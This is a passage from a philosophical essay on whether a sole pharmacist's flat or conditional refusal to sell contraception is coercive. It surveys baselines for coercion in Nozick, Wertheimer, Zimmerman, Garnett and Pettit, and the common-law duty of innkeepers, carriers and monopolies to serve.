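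"Slavery" is still too strong a word for most duties to serve. The people who hold Rothbard's physician in town during the epidemic give him no way to escape the duty, but a pharmacist with a duty to dispense could sell the shop or take a job that did not involve the drug. He might lose his livelihood, a serious burden, but nobody would own his labour.

His work also combines goods and labour in proportions that vary with the drug. If a pill needs no prescription, the law could require him to leave it on an open shelf beside a self-service till, which is close to opening a well. A prescription drug requires him to check the dose and hand over the packet himself. But the objector may find the shelf no easier to accept. The owner of the sacred spring would regard the settlers' drinking as sacrilege even if it required no work from him. The libertarian objection to forced labour protects a person's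 control over his own effort, so it protects Block's doctor, who only wants a holiday, as much as one who believes the treatment is wrong.

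## The view that refusal coerces only when the service is owed

Hayek and the libertarians both ended up relying on what people are entitled to. Other philosophers build entitlement into the definition of coercion. On their view, the pharmacist can coerce the woman by withholding the pill only if he owes it to her. The idea grew out of the problem of how to tell a threat from an offer in Nozick's 1969 essay *Coercion*.

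### What Nozick required of a coercer

Nozick began with an analysis by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré, on which the victim holds back partly because of a threat. *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives cases that show this is too broad. A man who hears "One more step, and you are dead!" may stop because he thinks the speaker is warning him about a loose rock, so Nozick added that the victim must know about the threat. The man may also recognise the threat but comply only because he doesn't want to upset the speaker, so the victim must act at least partly to avoid the threatened consequence.

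A robber who has bet a friend that his victim will refuse to pay hopes to fail, but he still coerces a victim who hands over the money. Nozick therefore required only that the threatener choose the consequence partly because it would make defiance worse for the victim, not that he want the victim to comply.

Nozick drew the last condition from an example in which someone says, "If you say another word, I'll turn my hearing aid off." The other person falls silent, but Nozick thought this was not coercion. Talking on would have been useless, but it would not have left him worse off than keeping quiet.

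A flat refusal works like the hearing aid. A pharmacist who says he never dispenses the pill makes it pointless for a woman to ask for it, but he does not coerce her into not asking, because asking would leave her no worse off than staying at home, apart from the wasted trip.

### Why a threat needs a baseline

A pharmacist proposes to sell a woman the pill if she first talks to his pastor, and to refuse if she doesn't. A robber's proposal has the same two-part form, since he will leave his victim alone if she hands over her purse and hurt her if she doesn't. So does a travel agent's, since the customer gets a holiday if she pays and no holiday if she doesn't.

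To tell threats from offers, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the half of the proposal that the recipient likes less with a baseline. People can normally keep their purses without getting hurt, so a robber who demands a purse is making a threat. They don't normally get free holidays, so a travel agent who sells one is making an offer. Even "your money or your life" could be an offer if a drug company said it to a dying patient.

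Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, shows why a theory of coercion needs a baseline. He imagines owning a first edition of *On Liberty* that someone else feels incomplete without. If he sets a very high price, he is in a sense demanding money and threatening to keep the book. Nozick's conditions on the threatener fit a bookseller who raises his prices about as well as they fit an armed robber. To say that only the robber coerces, one has to add that the buyer loses nothing by leaving without the book.

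When a pharmacist flatly refuses a woman the pill, he sets no condition she could meet to get it. Comparing that outcome with a baseline can show whether he has made her worse off, but not whether he has coerced her into anything.

### The slave and the drug supplier

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating the man or owning him.

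The drug supplier is the reverse case. He usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but today he will sell it only if the addict also beats someone up. This is a threat compared with what usually happens, but if he ought not to supply the drug at all, it is an offer compared with what ought to happen. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the right one is whichever the recipient prefers. The slave would rather not be beaten, and the addict would rather have his usual dose at the usual price, so both proposals are threats.

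The handout expresses doubt that the supplier is threatening anyone, since he seems only to have changed his terms, like a shop that raises the price of bread. Harry Frankfurt had a similar worry about a butcher who raises his prices. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* (Tretyakov, 2018) lists the conditions Frankfurt added in response. The customer must need the good, she must have no reasonable way of getting it elsewhere, and the seller must exploit her need and dependence. The teenager in the one-pharmacy town meets the first two conditions. But a pharmacist who refuses her outright gains nothing from her need, so it is hard to say that he exploits it.

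The predictive baseline also treats similar pharmacists very differently. Suppose one sold the pill for twenty years before joining a stricter church, and another has refused to sell it for twenty years. Both will now sell it to anyone who agrees to see their pastor. On this baseline, the first is making a threat and the second an offer, because nobody expected the second to sell it. A long record of refusing would protect a pharmacist from the charge of coercion, just as a long record of beatings would protect the slave owner.

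Michael Gorr proposed using the recipient's preferences as the baseline in every case, even when the other two baselines agree. But customers would prefer free electricity, so on this view, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia* points out, a company that threatened to cut them off for not paying their bills would be coercing them.

### Wertheimer's two tests

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the best-known defence of a moralised baseline, which depends on what the person is entitled to. Wertheimer drew two tests for coercion from American law on contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical procedures. First, the proposer must indicate that if the other person refuses, he will make her worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights. Second, she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. This second test also depends on morality. Someone threatened with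 a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but if he is told to commit murder, refusing is still a reasonable choice.

The number of other pharmacies matters mainly to the second test. Suppose that every pharmacist owes his customers the pill, but one will provide it only if the customer first talks to his pastor. In the city, he proposes to wrong the woman but does not coerce her, because she can use another pharmacy nearby. In the town, he coerces the teenager, who has no such alternative. If pharmacists don't owe anyone the pill, the same proposal is an offer in both places, however desperate the teenager is. The common view is therefore partly right about conditional refusals, but only if the pharmacist owes the customer the pill.

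Kiener describes some moralised theories on which threatening a legitimate act can still be coercive if the proposer ties it to an improper demand. In his example, someone threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person joins a clinical trial. Similarly, even if a pharmacist is free to refuse a woman the pill, it may be improper for him to use that freedom to make her see a pastor. If so, he could coerce her without owing her the pill. This exception would not cover a flat refusal, which is not tied to any demand.

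Wertheimer's approach also affects the pharmacist's possible complaint that a law threatening his licence coerces him into acting against his conscience. If the law is just, a strictly moralised view implies that it does not coerce him, since he has no right to be free of the penalty. That is hard to accept, because a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone and to be justified in doing so. Defenders of non-moralised views use this example, which suggests that the ordinary word "coercion" covers more than Wertheimer's tests do.

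### Two pharmacists who charge 50 dollars

*Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (Garnett, 2018) gives two examples that favour the moralised view. In each, a man urgently needs some medicine and pays a pharmacist $50 for it. The first pharmacist runs a private business, and $50 is a reasonable price that the man can easily afford. The second is publicly funded and has a duty to dispense the medicine free, but demands a $50 kickback. The man has little choice but to pay in either case, yet only the second pharmacist seems to act wrongly. The second case is also the only one in which the man could reclaim his money on the ground that he paid under coercion.

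The man's need, the price and the lack of alternatives are the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. In the second case, however, he had a right to the medicine without paying. The pair is good evidence that someone can control something indispensable and set terms for it without coercing people, at least in the sense of "coercion" that entitles them to their money back. Garnett thinks the word also has a second sense, subjection to another person's will, which does not require a violation of rights.

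The pair does not prove that only a moral difference could separate the cases. Garnett accepts that one can always find some non-moral difference, but argues that it matters only because of the moral difference that goes with it. One non-moral difference here is that the public has already paid for the man to get the medicine free, and the corrupt pharmacist is obstructing this. Someone could hold that this obstruction, rather than the moral difference, makes the demand coercive. Both pharmacists hand over the medicine in the end, so neither case settles whether a flat refusal can coerce.

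### How the provider came to be the only one

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, developed a test based on that kind of obstruction. He thought the moralised view wrongly explained why coercion is bad. People object to coercion because it takes away freedom, but if a proposal is coercive because it breaches a duty, the breach explains the wrong and the loss of freedom plays no part. Zimmerman conceded that the slave owner is making an offer, since the slave would rather have the choice than not. He called the offer coercive because the slave would strongly prefer to be free and could feasibly be free, but the owner prevents it.

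To test the idea, Zimmerman imagined an island with two factories, both offering miserable jobs. One owner kidnaps a man from the mainland, where there is better work, and abandons him on the beach. The kidnapper plans to offer him a choice between a job and starvation, but the other owner gets there first with the same offer. Zimmerman held that both owners exploit the man, but that only the kidnapper's offer is coercive, because only the kidnapper put him in a position where he had to accept.

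Zimmerman made the same distinction between monopolists. A man who quietly buys up all the penicillin and charges an infected patient an outrageous price coerces the patient. A man who charges the same price because he has the only supply left, after everyone else's was destroyed through no act of his, merely exploits the patient. A pharmacist who bought the empty shop across the street to keep competitors out is like the first man, and one whose competitor has retired is like the second. A customer could not tell the two pharmacists apart, but Zimmerman's test distinguishes them without first deciding what either owes her.

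Alexander (1983), in *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers*, objected that the test makes every offer coercive. An employer who offers Alexander $10,000 a week to teach also prevents him from writing cheques on its bank account, which he would much prefer to teaching. Alexander saw only three ways for Zimmerman to explain why this is not the relevant kind of prevention. The first is to distinguish acts from omissions, but the second factory owner also acts when he keeps the stranded man out of his safe. The second is to say that the owner is entitled to guard the safe, but that is a judgement about rights. The third is to ask whether the person would have had what he wanted if the proposer did not exist.

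That last question is hard to answer in a small town. Without its present pharmacist, the town might have had one who sold the pill, or it might have had no pharmacy at all. If it would have had one who sold the pill, the present pharmacist prevents the woman from getting it merely by having opened first. He may have no way of knowing which is true.

In his reply, *More on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), Zimmerman accepted something close to Alexander's third suggestion but narrowed it. To coerce, the proposer must stop the other person from getting what he wants by his own efforts or with other people's help. The employer who stops the islander from building a boat meets that condition, but the pharmacist who merely opened first does not, if he does nothing to stop a customer from driving to the next town or a competitor from opening.

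Zimmerman also admitted that his distinction breaks down once someone has a monopoly, because the only ways to keep the thing from another person are then to withhold it or to stop her from taking it. He suggested that a monopolist who acted to acquire the whole supply prevents others from having it, whereas one who became the only holder by accident merely withholds it. Tretyakov concludes that the line between coercion and exploitation disappears for monopolies and that the theory is incoherent. That seems too harsh for pharmacies, where one can often find out whether the owner bought up his competitors.

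His reasons may be harder to establish. He might have bought a failing shop to get its customers, without thinking about contraception. Zimmerman was unsure whether intention always matters, but he thought it sometimes does. He compared two prosecutors who charge a man with heroin trafficking and then offer him a lesser charge in return for evidence. One believes he can prove trafficking, while the other knows the case is weak and brings the charge to frighten the man into a deal. Only the second seemed to Zimmerman to be coercing the man.

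An editor of the journal put a harder pair of cases to Zimmerman. In the first, a man saves up for a car he needs to earn a living, and years later someone steals it and offers to return it if he does a disagreeable task. In the second, the man originally stole the car, and its owner takes it back after many years and makes the same offer. The prevention test seems to treat the two offers alike. Zimmerman said he was not sure about the second case, and that we might have to give up some intuitions for a good theory. But the owner in the second case seems freer to set terms than the thief in the first, and this is hard to explain without mentioning who owns the car.

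Zimmerman did count some refusals as prevention. He imagined a factory owner who plans to sell but calls off the sale on learning that the buyers are workers who want to run the factory themselves. The owner would have sold in the normal course of events, so his refusal prevents the workers from escaping their position. A pharmacist who orders any other lawful drug on request but refuses to order contraceptives might also be preventing something, depending on whether his normal practice is to order whatever people ask for or to order everything except contraceptives. But Zimmerman locates the coercion in the owner's continuing offer of wages to the workers, and a pharmacist who refuses outright makes no offer.

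### Four baselines in the one-pharmacy town

The table applies the four baselines to a pharmacist who has never sold the pill and did nothing to drive out competitors. In one case he refuses outright, and in the other he agrees to sell it only after the woman has talked to his pastor.

| Baseline | Flat refusal | Sale only after a talk with the pastor |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive: what usually happens | She is no worse off than she expected to be | An offer, though it would be a threat if he used to sell the pill without conditions |
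| Moralised: what he owes her | A wrong if he owes her the pill, but he demands nothing | A threat if he owes her the pill without conditions, and coercive if she has no reasonable alternative; otherwise an offer |
| Preference: what she would like to happen | Worse than she would like, but he demands nothing | A threat, but so is charging any price she would rather not pay |
| Prevention: what she could get if he did not obstruct her | He withholds the pill but does not stop her from getting it elsewhere | Exploitation at most, though it could be coercive if he had kept competitors out |

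The pharmacist's flat refusal does not count as coercion on any of the four, even if he owes the woman the pill. A case Zimmerman takes from the philosopher Daniel Lyons helps explain why. A man has owed a woman money for so long that she has given up hope of getting it back. He then offers to repay her if she does a disagreeable job for him. He is using her own money to make her work, which looks like coercion. If he had just kept not paying, he would have wronged her without making her do anything. A pharmacist who flatly refuses to provide a pill he owes is like the debtor who doesn't pay.

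### Whether the duty has to come first

On a moralised view, one has to know that the lone pharmacist owes the woman the pill before one can say that he coerces her by withholding it. It is therefore circular to argue, as people who call his refusal coercive often do, that he must sell her the pill because refusing coerces her. They point out that nobody else can supply it, but being the only pharmacist in town does not show that he owes it to her.

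Hale noticed this circularity, and Zwolinski describes it too, in a passage quoted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2012). Sanchez (2007), in *Defining Coercion, Take Two*, concluded that people might as well argue about rights directly. Zimmerman had complained that once the argument about rights was over, nobody would care whether wage bargains were coercive.

A defender of the moralised view can answer that the concept of coercion is still useful once we know what was owed. If we know that the man in Garnett's example had a right to free medicine, the pharmacist's coercion explains why he can reclaim his $50. Dominance matters here too, since a man who could easily have gone to an honest pharmacist would have a weaker claim to have had no choice. This is a good answer for someone who wants her money back, or who resents having had to visit a pastor, but the woman who still needs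 the pill must first show that the pharmacist owes it to her.

### Where a duty to dispense could come from

One possible source of a duty to serve is reliance. Like Hayek's settlers, a woman might have moved to the town because its pharmacy sold what she needed. If the pharmacist has sold the pill for years, her reliance could oblige him to give notice before he stops, or to keep selling it until she can make other arrangements. Reliance could not create such a duty for a pharmacist who put up a sign on opening day saying he would never stock the pill.

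The duty might also come from the monopoly his licence gives him, or from a public calling, if opening a business to everyone commits its owner to serving whoever comes in. Either argument could apply to the city pharmacist too. His refusal might then wrong the woman even though she can get the pill round the corner, in which case the first half of the common view would be false.

Dominance matters more directly when the duty to serve rests on need. Zimmerman quotes the philosopher John Harris on a bystander who could easily help a drunk man lying face down in a puddle. Harris argued that the bystander has a duty to save the man because he will die if nobody does. A bystander alone with the man cannot leave the rescue to anyone else, so being the only person who can help matters even if walking away would not be coercive.

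But the bystander gives up little in that rescue, whereas the pharmacist would have to do something he believes is wrong. Other people could also help the teenager. A neighbour with a car could drive her the 50 miles to the next pharmacy, perhaps without any moral objection. If her need alone creates the duty, it is not clear why it should fall on the pharmacist before it falls on the neighbour.

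## The view that the wrong is dependence on another's will

A woman may resent needing the pharmacist's permission whether or not he owes her the pill. Several philosophers think this dependence is bad even if he has breached no duty. They disagree about whether to call it coercion and who should remedy it.

### Coercion as a harm

Garnett's example of the two pharmacists supported the moralised view, but he thinks that view leaves out part of what people mean by coercion. He imagines someone deeply in love whose partner threatens to leave unless she cuts ties with her religious community. The partner has every right to leave. But if she gives in, she is living by someone else's purposes out of fear. This is coercion in Garnett's second sense, which is a bad thing in a person's life, like ignorance.

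He sets three conditions for coercing someone in this way by arranging her options. First, she must act because she believes that nothing else will save her from an outcome below some threshold of badness. A threat to pour her tea down the sink does not meet this condition, since she can easily defy it. Second, the other person must have closed off her alternatives, or deceived her about them, in order to get her to act. Sabotaging a bridge to change her route meets this condition, but warning her that a bridge is unsafe does not. Third, the two must not be acting for the same reasons. If a friend gives her a painkiller only to relieve her pain, and she takes it for that reason, she is serving nobody else's ends. She does serve the friend's ends if the friend also wants to test a new drug on her.

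In the one-pharmacy town, a pharmacist who will sell the teenager the pill only after she talks to his pastor meets all three conditions. She goes because she has no other way to get the pill in time, he set the requirement to make her go, and he wants her to hear the pastor while she only wants the pill. In the city she could go to another pharmacy, so the condition about alternatives isn't met. The conditions don't depend on whether he owes her the pill, so in this sense of coercion the common view is right about conditional refusals even if pharmacists have no duty to dispense.

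A flat refusal fails the condition about the other person's aim. A woman whose pharmacist refuses to serve her may have no acceptable alternative to driving 50 miles to the next pharmacy, but he did not refuse in order to make her drive there, and her trip serves no purpose of his. If she cannot travel and goes without, he has not made her do anything.

Whether a standing refusal meets the three conditions depends on the policy's purpose. Merely posting a sign that the shop does not stock the drug is no different from a flat refusal. But a policy of refusing insulin to anyone who bought emergency contraception elsewhere would meet all three conditions, because a diabetic might give up the contraception to keep her insulin, as the owner intended.

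Garnett also describes a weaker relation, in which a person is subject to the will of someone who is not trying to influence her. His example is a violent husband too self-absorbed to notice that his wife arranges her life around his rages. Women in the town might similarly come to live as the pharmacist would like, perhaps by giving up sex, though he never set out to change them. But the woman who drives to the next pharmacy is not doing anything he wants, so even this weaker relation does not cover her.

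On this account, some deals that few people would object to are also coercive. Garnett argues that a starving man who sells a kidney is equally coerced whether he gets a thousand dollars or a million, because he has no real choice at either price, although only the low price clearly exploits him. By the same reasoning, the only pharmacist in town coerces a sick customer by selling him medicine at a fair price. Garnett can consistently reply that this is a real harm which the medicine outweighs, but then showing that a refusal or a sale is coercive in his second sense does not show that the provider should have acted differently.

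### Coercion without a demand

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, drops the requirement that coercion involve a demand. He treats coercion as the use of a large advantage in power to constrain what someone else can do, and his model cases include handcuffing and imprisonment. A jailer coerces a prisoner without asking him for anything. On this view, a flat refusal may be coercive even though it demands nothing, depending on whether the refuser has that kind of power.

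Cutting someone off from food, shelter or tools can disable them almost as thoroughly as locking them up. Like Hale, Anderson notes that this usually works only because force already protects property. He thinks a monopolist or a few colluding firms can hold such power over goods like water, housing, medical care and banking. Being shut out of payment and credit services could severely restrict a person's life, even more so when a handful of institutions act together. He doubts that a threat to stop trading is usually more than an inconvenience when there are many suppliers.

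He also compares a parking fine with the penalties that a private association imposes on its members. The association may charge more, but it can do little to a member who no longer cares about belonging. The state can keep raising the penalties on a driver who ignores the fine, until he can do almost nothing. The pharmacist falls between the two, because he cannot keep raising the penalty, but the teenager cannot escape his power by ceasing to care whether she is pregnant.

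His power is also narrow, since he cannot stop her from working, travelling or buying food. This is not decisive, because Anderson allows that control over a few crucial activities may be enough, and an unwanted pregnancy can disrupt many. The pharmacist's purpose matters more. On this account a coercer aims to constrain or alter what others do, and an objector who only wants to keep out of the transaction has no such aim. How he came by his power also matters. Anderson distinguishes a passer-by who finds a man trapped in a hole from someone who dug the hole and pushed him in.

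On this view, a pharmacist does not coerce the woman if his rival has retired and he refuses only for the sake of his own conscience. He probably does coerce her if he bought out his rival to keep the drug out of town, even though he asks nothing of her. Hale would have called him coercive in both cases, but Anderson can explain why he is coercive only in the second.

### Dependence on a pharmacist who serves everyone

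The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that one person dominates another if he has the unchecked power to interfere in her choices, whether or not he uses it. He draws on a tradition going back to the Roman republic, in which a slave with a kind master was still unfree because he could do as he liked only while the master allowed it. Similarly, an employer who could sack workers for their political opinions, but lets them speak, still dominates them. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs or gaining access to material resources. In his view, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

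Withholding a service is less clearly interference. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, an article applying these ideas to health care, quotes a republican example of a pharmacist who refuses "without good reason" to sell an urgently needed medicine, and counts this as interference. A pharmacist who refuses on grounds of conscience will answer that he has a good reason. If he is right, he does not interfere, and the question is again what he owes his customers. The article partly avoids this difficulty by also considering what it calls assistive arbitrary power, the uncontrolled power to help or not to help. It leaves open whether such power is strictly domination, but argues that the power can threaten freedom in much the same way when it covers basic needs and the person has few alternatives.

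On this view, the women of the town depend on their pharmacist even if he sells the pill to all of them. The pharmacist who sold it for twenty years before joining a stricter church gave them no reason to complain until then, but their access had always depended on his religious opinions.

If the pharmacist has a firm policy of refusing, people might even be less exposed to his will than if he decided case by case, which would give them a reason to flatter him. Some republicans hold that power is no longer arbitrary once publicly known rules reliably constrain it, and with a sign in the window, people at least know what to expect. But the pharmacist wrote the sign and can change it. According to the article, fixed rules may not be enough if nobody controls the person who makes them.

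The account explains the women's dependence better than it explains what is wrong with refusing. A woman who gets the pill and one who is refused it were equally in his power when they walked in. The woman he refused has a further complaint, which his power over her is not enough to explain.

### Why one rival matters and six may not

Pettit counts two ways of doing something as one option if the difference does not matter to the person choosing; his example is writing to a newspaper by post or by email. This helps with the case of the competing pharmacy that closes on a Friday evening. While both shops are open, buying the pill from either is the same option, so one pharmacist's refusal leaves it in place. Once the competitor closes, the same refusal removes the option, so the remaining pharmacist has gained power over his customers. The political theorist Frank Lovett, whose work the medical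 article uses, makes dependence a matter of degree. On such accounts it grows with the cost and risk of leaving, which suits the case of a town whose next pharmacy is 50 miles away.

*Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019) objects that if the mere possibility of arbitrary interference takes away freedom, markets are a serious problem for this theory, because any shop might turn a customer away. Pettit answers a similar charge by distinguishing power that someone already has from power they might acquire. On Friday morning, the city pharmacist might soon be the only one. That is a reason for concern if it is likely, but he does not yet dominate anyone. This answer defends competitive markets but not a sole seller, and it is hard to apply to several sellers who all refuse.

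Pettit thinks a group can dominate someone, but only under certain conditions. Hostile racist customers in a café, for example, dominate a newcomer when each knows that the others would back him if he told the newcomer to leave. Six pharmacists could form such a group if they rely on one another to keep refusing, but not if they refuse independently, even though the woman is no better off in that case. One might say instead that she depends on each of the six separately, since each can decide whether she gets the pill while the other five refuse.

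Garnett's view has more trouble when every provider sets the same condition. He accepts that a worker with two acceptable job offers is subject to neither employer, even if the jobs are identical, unless employers as a class can have something like a will of their own. If all six pharmacists independently required the customer to talk with a pastor, his account might imply that she was subject to nobody's will, though she would have to see a pastor whichever shop she chose. AI developers with matching usage policies raise the same problem.

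### Whether domination is only inequality

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misdescribed their own complaint. In his view, people chiefly object to ranking below someone else, and talk of domination expresses this imperfectly. Pettit replies that domination can occur without inferiority. A person can be in another's power without knowing it, whereas inferiority, as Kolodny understands it, depends on how people regard the difference in power. A corporation can dominate an individual, though Kolodny thinks it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective body. A mugger can briefly dominate a victim who is much more powerful in the rest of life.

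The two ideas also give different results for the town. Kolodny thinks that inequalities of power are less objectionable when they are occasional, confined to one part of life or easy to escape. The pharmacist's power over contraception seldom matters to any one customer, and the woman may be richer and more respected than he is, so her complaint about rank is fairly weak. But if she cannot leave town, she depends on him completely on the day she needs the pill.

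If the pharmacist sells the pill to married women but refuses unmarried women, inequality describes the wrong better than dependence does. He treats some customers as less worthy than others, and having another pharmacy nearby would not change that. A discriminatory refusal can therefore be objectionable even in the city, where nobody depends on him.

### Private land and public roads

Pettit thinks a complaint about dependence can be against the state, because it could put things right, even when nobody has done wrong. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein divides responsibility similarly in *Force and Freedom* (2009), his reconstruction of Kant's political philosophy. For Ripstein, people are independent if they decide which purposes their own bodies and property will serve. Someone who buys the last carton of milk ruins a neighbour's plan to make pancakes but takes nothing that belonged to the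 neighbour. In the same way, the last pharmacist in town takes nothing from the woman by declining to use his stock and labour for her purposes.

Ripstein then considers a world in which all land is private. Each owner who refuses to let people cross is only declining to lend what is his. But someone whose land is surrounded could not visit or trade with anyone further away unless her neighbours allowed it. Public roads solve this by guaranteeing "a path from every piece of privately held land to every other" (quoted in the course blog post *Ripstein's Channeling of Kantian Ideals*, 2023). The state has the duty to provide these roads, and no particular farmer has to open his field.

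Kyla Ebels-Duggan objects that the surrounded person can still make agreements with her immediate neighbours, and that those who refuse her passage seem to do no more than the person who bought the milk. Ripstein treats the cases differently because losing the milk defeats one purpose, whereas losing every route out gives the neighbours control over every purpose that involves dealing with other willing people.

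By that standard a pharmacy is more like the milk. The pill may matter far more than pancakes, but it is still a single product with a single purpose. A railway, a telephone network or a bank is closer to a road, because people need it to reach everyone else. The argument might still extend to medicine through its treatment of poverty. *Ripstein's Channeling of Kantian Ideals* applies it to homelessness, which leaves people directly dependent on others, and an urgent medical need can do the same. The state would then have to ensure that the teenager could get the pill, perhaps by paying for a courier or a public clinic, but the pharmacist could still refuse.

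The legal scholar Larissa Katz objects to this division of labour and looks for a way, within Kant's framework, to better reconcile owners' rights with other people's interests. One difficulty is that the teenager may need the pill before the state has acted. Garnett suggests that in extreme cases the owner may be at fault too. Someone who buys land that leaves another person entirely hemmed in may violate her right to some minimum of freedom, even though the purchase would otherwise have been legitimate. On that view, a landowner might have to open a gate before the state has built a road.

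## The duty to serve in the law of inns, carriers and monopolies

By the early seventeenth century, English judges agreed that an innkeeper with a free room had to take in any traveller who could pay. They came to put a similar duty on common carriers, the businesses that move people or goods for the public. The historical evidence mostly suggests that they did this for reasons other than travellers having nowhere else to go, which weakens the law's support for the view that a dominant provider has a duty to serve.

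### Inns that had competitors

At the start of the twentieth century, the law professor Bruce Wyman argued that the duty to serve arose because medieval inns had a virtual monopoly. Bogen (1996), in *The Innkeeper's Tale*, thinks the evidence contradicts this. In 1623 the authorities indicted four people for the nuisance of setting up inns, and the judges discussed how to prevent "the multitude of inns", yet they all accepted that an innkeeper had to receive anyone he had room for. Travellers turned away by an inn could often stay in a private house or with the church. Many small towns had only one or two carpenters or tailors, but these tradesmen generally had no duty to serve everybody.

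Bogen traces innkeepers' duty to serve to thefts from their guests. In 1345 a London lodger, William Beaubek, sued his innkeeper after someone took a strongbox from his room. The court made the innkeeper pay after finding that the inn's employees had stolen it. Later that century the king's courts also began to hold innkeepers liable for what their guests lost. Without a duty to serve, an innkeeper could have escaped this liability by admitting only guests who agreed to bear any loss themselves. Roman law had allowed such agreements, and had justified the innkeeper's liability by his freedom to reject guests.

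In White's Case (1558), an English innkeeper said that he had refused a guest because the inn was full, and that the guest had insisted on squeezing in with the others. The court accepted that such a guest bore his own loss, but said that he could sue if the inn had not really been full. An innkeeper with a spare room therefore could not make a guest give up his claim in return for a bed.

If Bogen is right, the ban on refusing guests helped to prevent conditional refusals. The link is clearer in France, where a royal ordinance of 1563 fixed the price of meals at inns and forbade innkeepers to refuse travellers without cause. Three centuries later, a French court held that the ban on refusal had existed only to enforce the prices and had lapsed with them. A seller who may refuse outright can usually evade a limit on his terms by threatening to refuse. This is a reason to forbid flat refusals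 even if they coerce nobody, though that reason is weaker against someone who refuses every customer on grounds of conscience.

Bogen has to infer much of this, because he found no medieval case in which a traveller sued simply for being turned away. The loss was usually below the forty-shilling minimum for the king's courts. Judges mentioned the duty in passing, and in 1460 two of them disagreed about whether it existed. In 1537 a lecturer at Gray's Inn said that a customer could sue a blacksmith who maliciously refused to shoe his horse when no other smith was available, but that a traveller could not sue an innkeeper for refusing him. So at least one lawyer thought the lack of an alternative mattered, though not for inns. Bogen allows that a stranded traveller's plight may have contributed to the rule.

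A business can have a legal duty to serve without being dominant, as innkeepers did. Dominance might also create such a duty, since the law may have more than one reason for imposing it. The law of inns also counts against the first half of the common view, that a refusal is harmless when there is another provider, because a traveller who could have walked to the next inn still had a complaint against the one that refused him.

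### The sign over the door and the traveller at midnight

Another explanation is that innkeepers and carriers hold themselves out as serving the public. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that an innkeeper who hangs out a sign makes "an implied engagement" to take in everyone who travels that way. In 1701, in a case about government notes that went missing in the post, Chief Justice Holt had similarly said that anyone who professed a public employment was bound to serve the public to the full extent of it.

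The headnote to the King's Bench report of *Lane v Sir Robert Cotton and Sir Thomas Frankland* states that the head of a public office was not responsible. This contradicts Ray's claim in *Off the Rails* (2024) that the court held a postmaster liable for the lost letter. Holt was in the minority, so lawyers who cite him for a general duty to serve are citing the losing opinion. His statement also came at least a century after innkeepers had acquired the duty, as Bogen points out, so it cannot explain where the duty came from.

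Bogen objects to this theory mainly because inviting people to ask for a service is not a promise to provide it. Roman innkeepers also dealt with the public, yet they could reject guests. The theory also favours a business that announces its limits. A pharmacist whose sign has always said he does not sell the pill never held himself out as selling it, even if his is the only pharmacy in town. One could answer that he held himself out as a pharmacist and that the law decides what this includes, but then the duty depends more on his licence than on his sign.

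Ray thinks courts kept the special duties for innkeepers and carriers because travellers are vulnerable. In *Rex v. Ivens* (1835), an innkeeper refused a man who arrived after midnight on a Sunday. The judge said that travellers most need an inn when they are far from home at night. In 1849 a Georgia court held that a health resort was not an inn, because people came for the season and could arrange terms in advance. The same reasoning would apply better to emergency contraception than to ordinary birth-control pills.

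Ray finds no evidence that the law ever limited the duty to inns with no competitor nearby. He notices that this is a difficulty, because one would expect such a limit if the purpose was to keep travellers from being stranded. He cites Holt's remark that having several inns on a road does not excuse the innkeeper, but Holt was talking about a guest who had lost his goods, not one whom the inn had refused.

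Perhaps the law could protect the traveller only by binding every inn. A man arriving at midnight cannot easily find out which other inns have room. If each of six innkeepers could refuse him because the other five might take him, he might have nowhere to sleep. The judges did not give this reason, but it would explain why a rule about people with nowhere else to go also applied to inns with competitors. It would also be a reason to impose a duty to serve on all the pharmacies in a city before the last willing one closes.

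### The wine warehouse and the grain elevators

Monopoly mattered more directly in cases about prices. In *Allnutt v. Inglis* (1810), the London Dock Company had the only warehouses in which importers could lawfully store wine before paying import duty, and it claimed that it could charge whatever it liked. Lord Ellenborough held that anyone who took the benefit of a monopoly had to perform the duty attached to it "on reasonable terms". That duty might end if the Crown allowed other warehouses to take the wine. On Ray's reading, the company could not escape the duty by putting its buildings to another use while no others were available. Another judge in the case was willing to assume that it could.

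The case leaves some doubt about whether the monopoly mattered in itself or only because the state had granted it. The judges relied on Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge who had written about public wharves. Hale thought the owner of such a wharf had to charge moderate rates if it was the only one with a royal licence, or if there was "no other wharf in that port". He did not mention any privilege from the state in the second ground. But when Ellenborough restated that ground, he described the owner of the only wharf "authorized" to receive goods. He then said a "virtual monopoly" in the place was enough, which suggests a licence might not be necessary.

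In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the same passages to uphold a law capping what Chicago's grain elevators could charge. The elevators were huge warehouses that moved grain between trains and ships. Nine firms controlled all fourteen of them and agreed on rates, which they published every January. Munn and Scott had built theirs with their own money on leased land, and the state fined them $100 for operating without a licence and charging more than the legal maximum. The Court held that people who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control while they continue that use. It thought the elevators might be a "virtual" monopoly, since they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed.

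*Munn* therefore supports the idea that several firms acting alike can be dominant together. Illinois's lawyers argued that people who had to deal with such a business were "under a moral duress to submit to his terms". But the elevator owners were eager to store grain, and the dispute was over what they could charge. A maximum price, like Hayek's rule of equal treatment, does not help someone whom a provider refuses to serve. The Court also said that an owner could withdraw from public control by giving up the business, so a pharmacist in the same position could close his shop.

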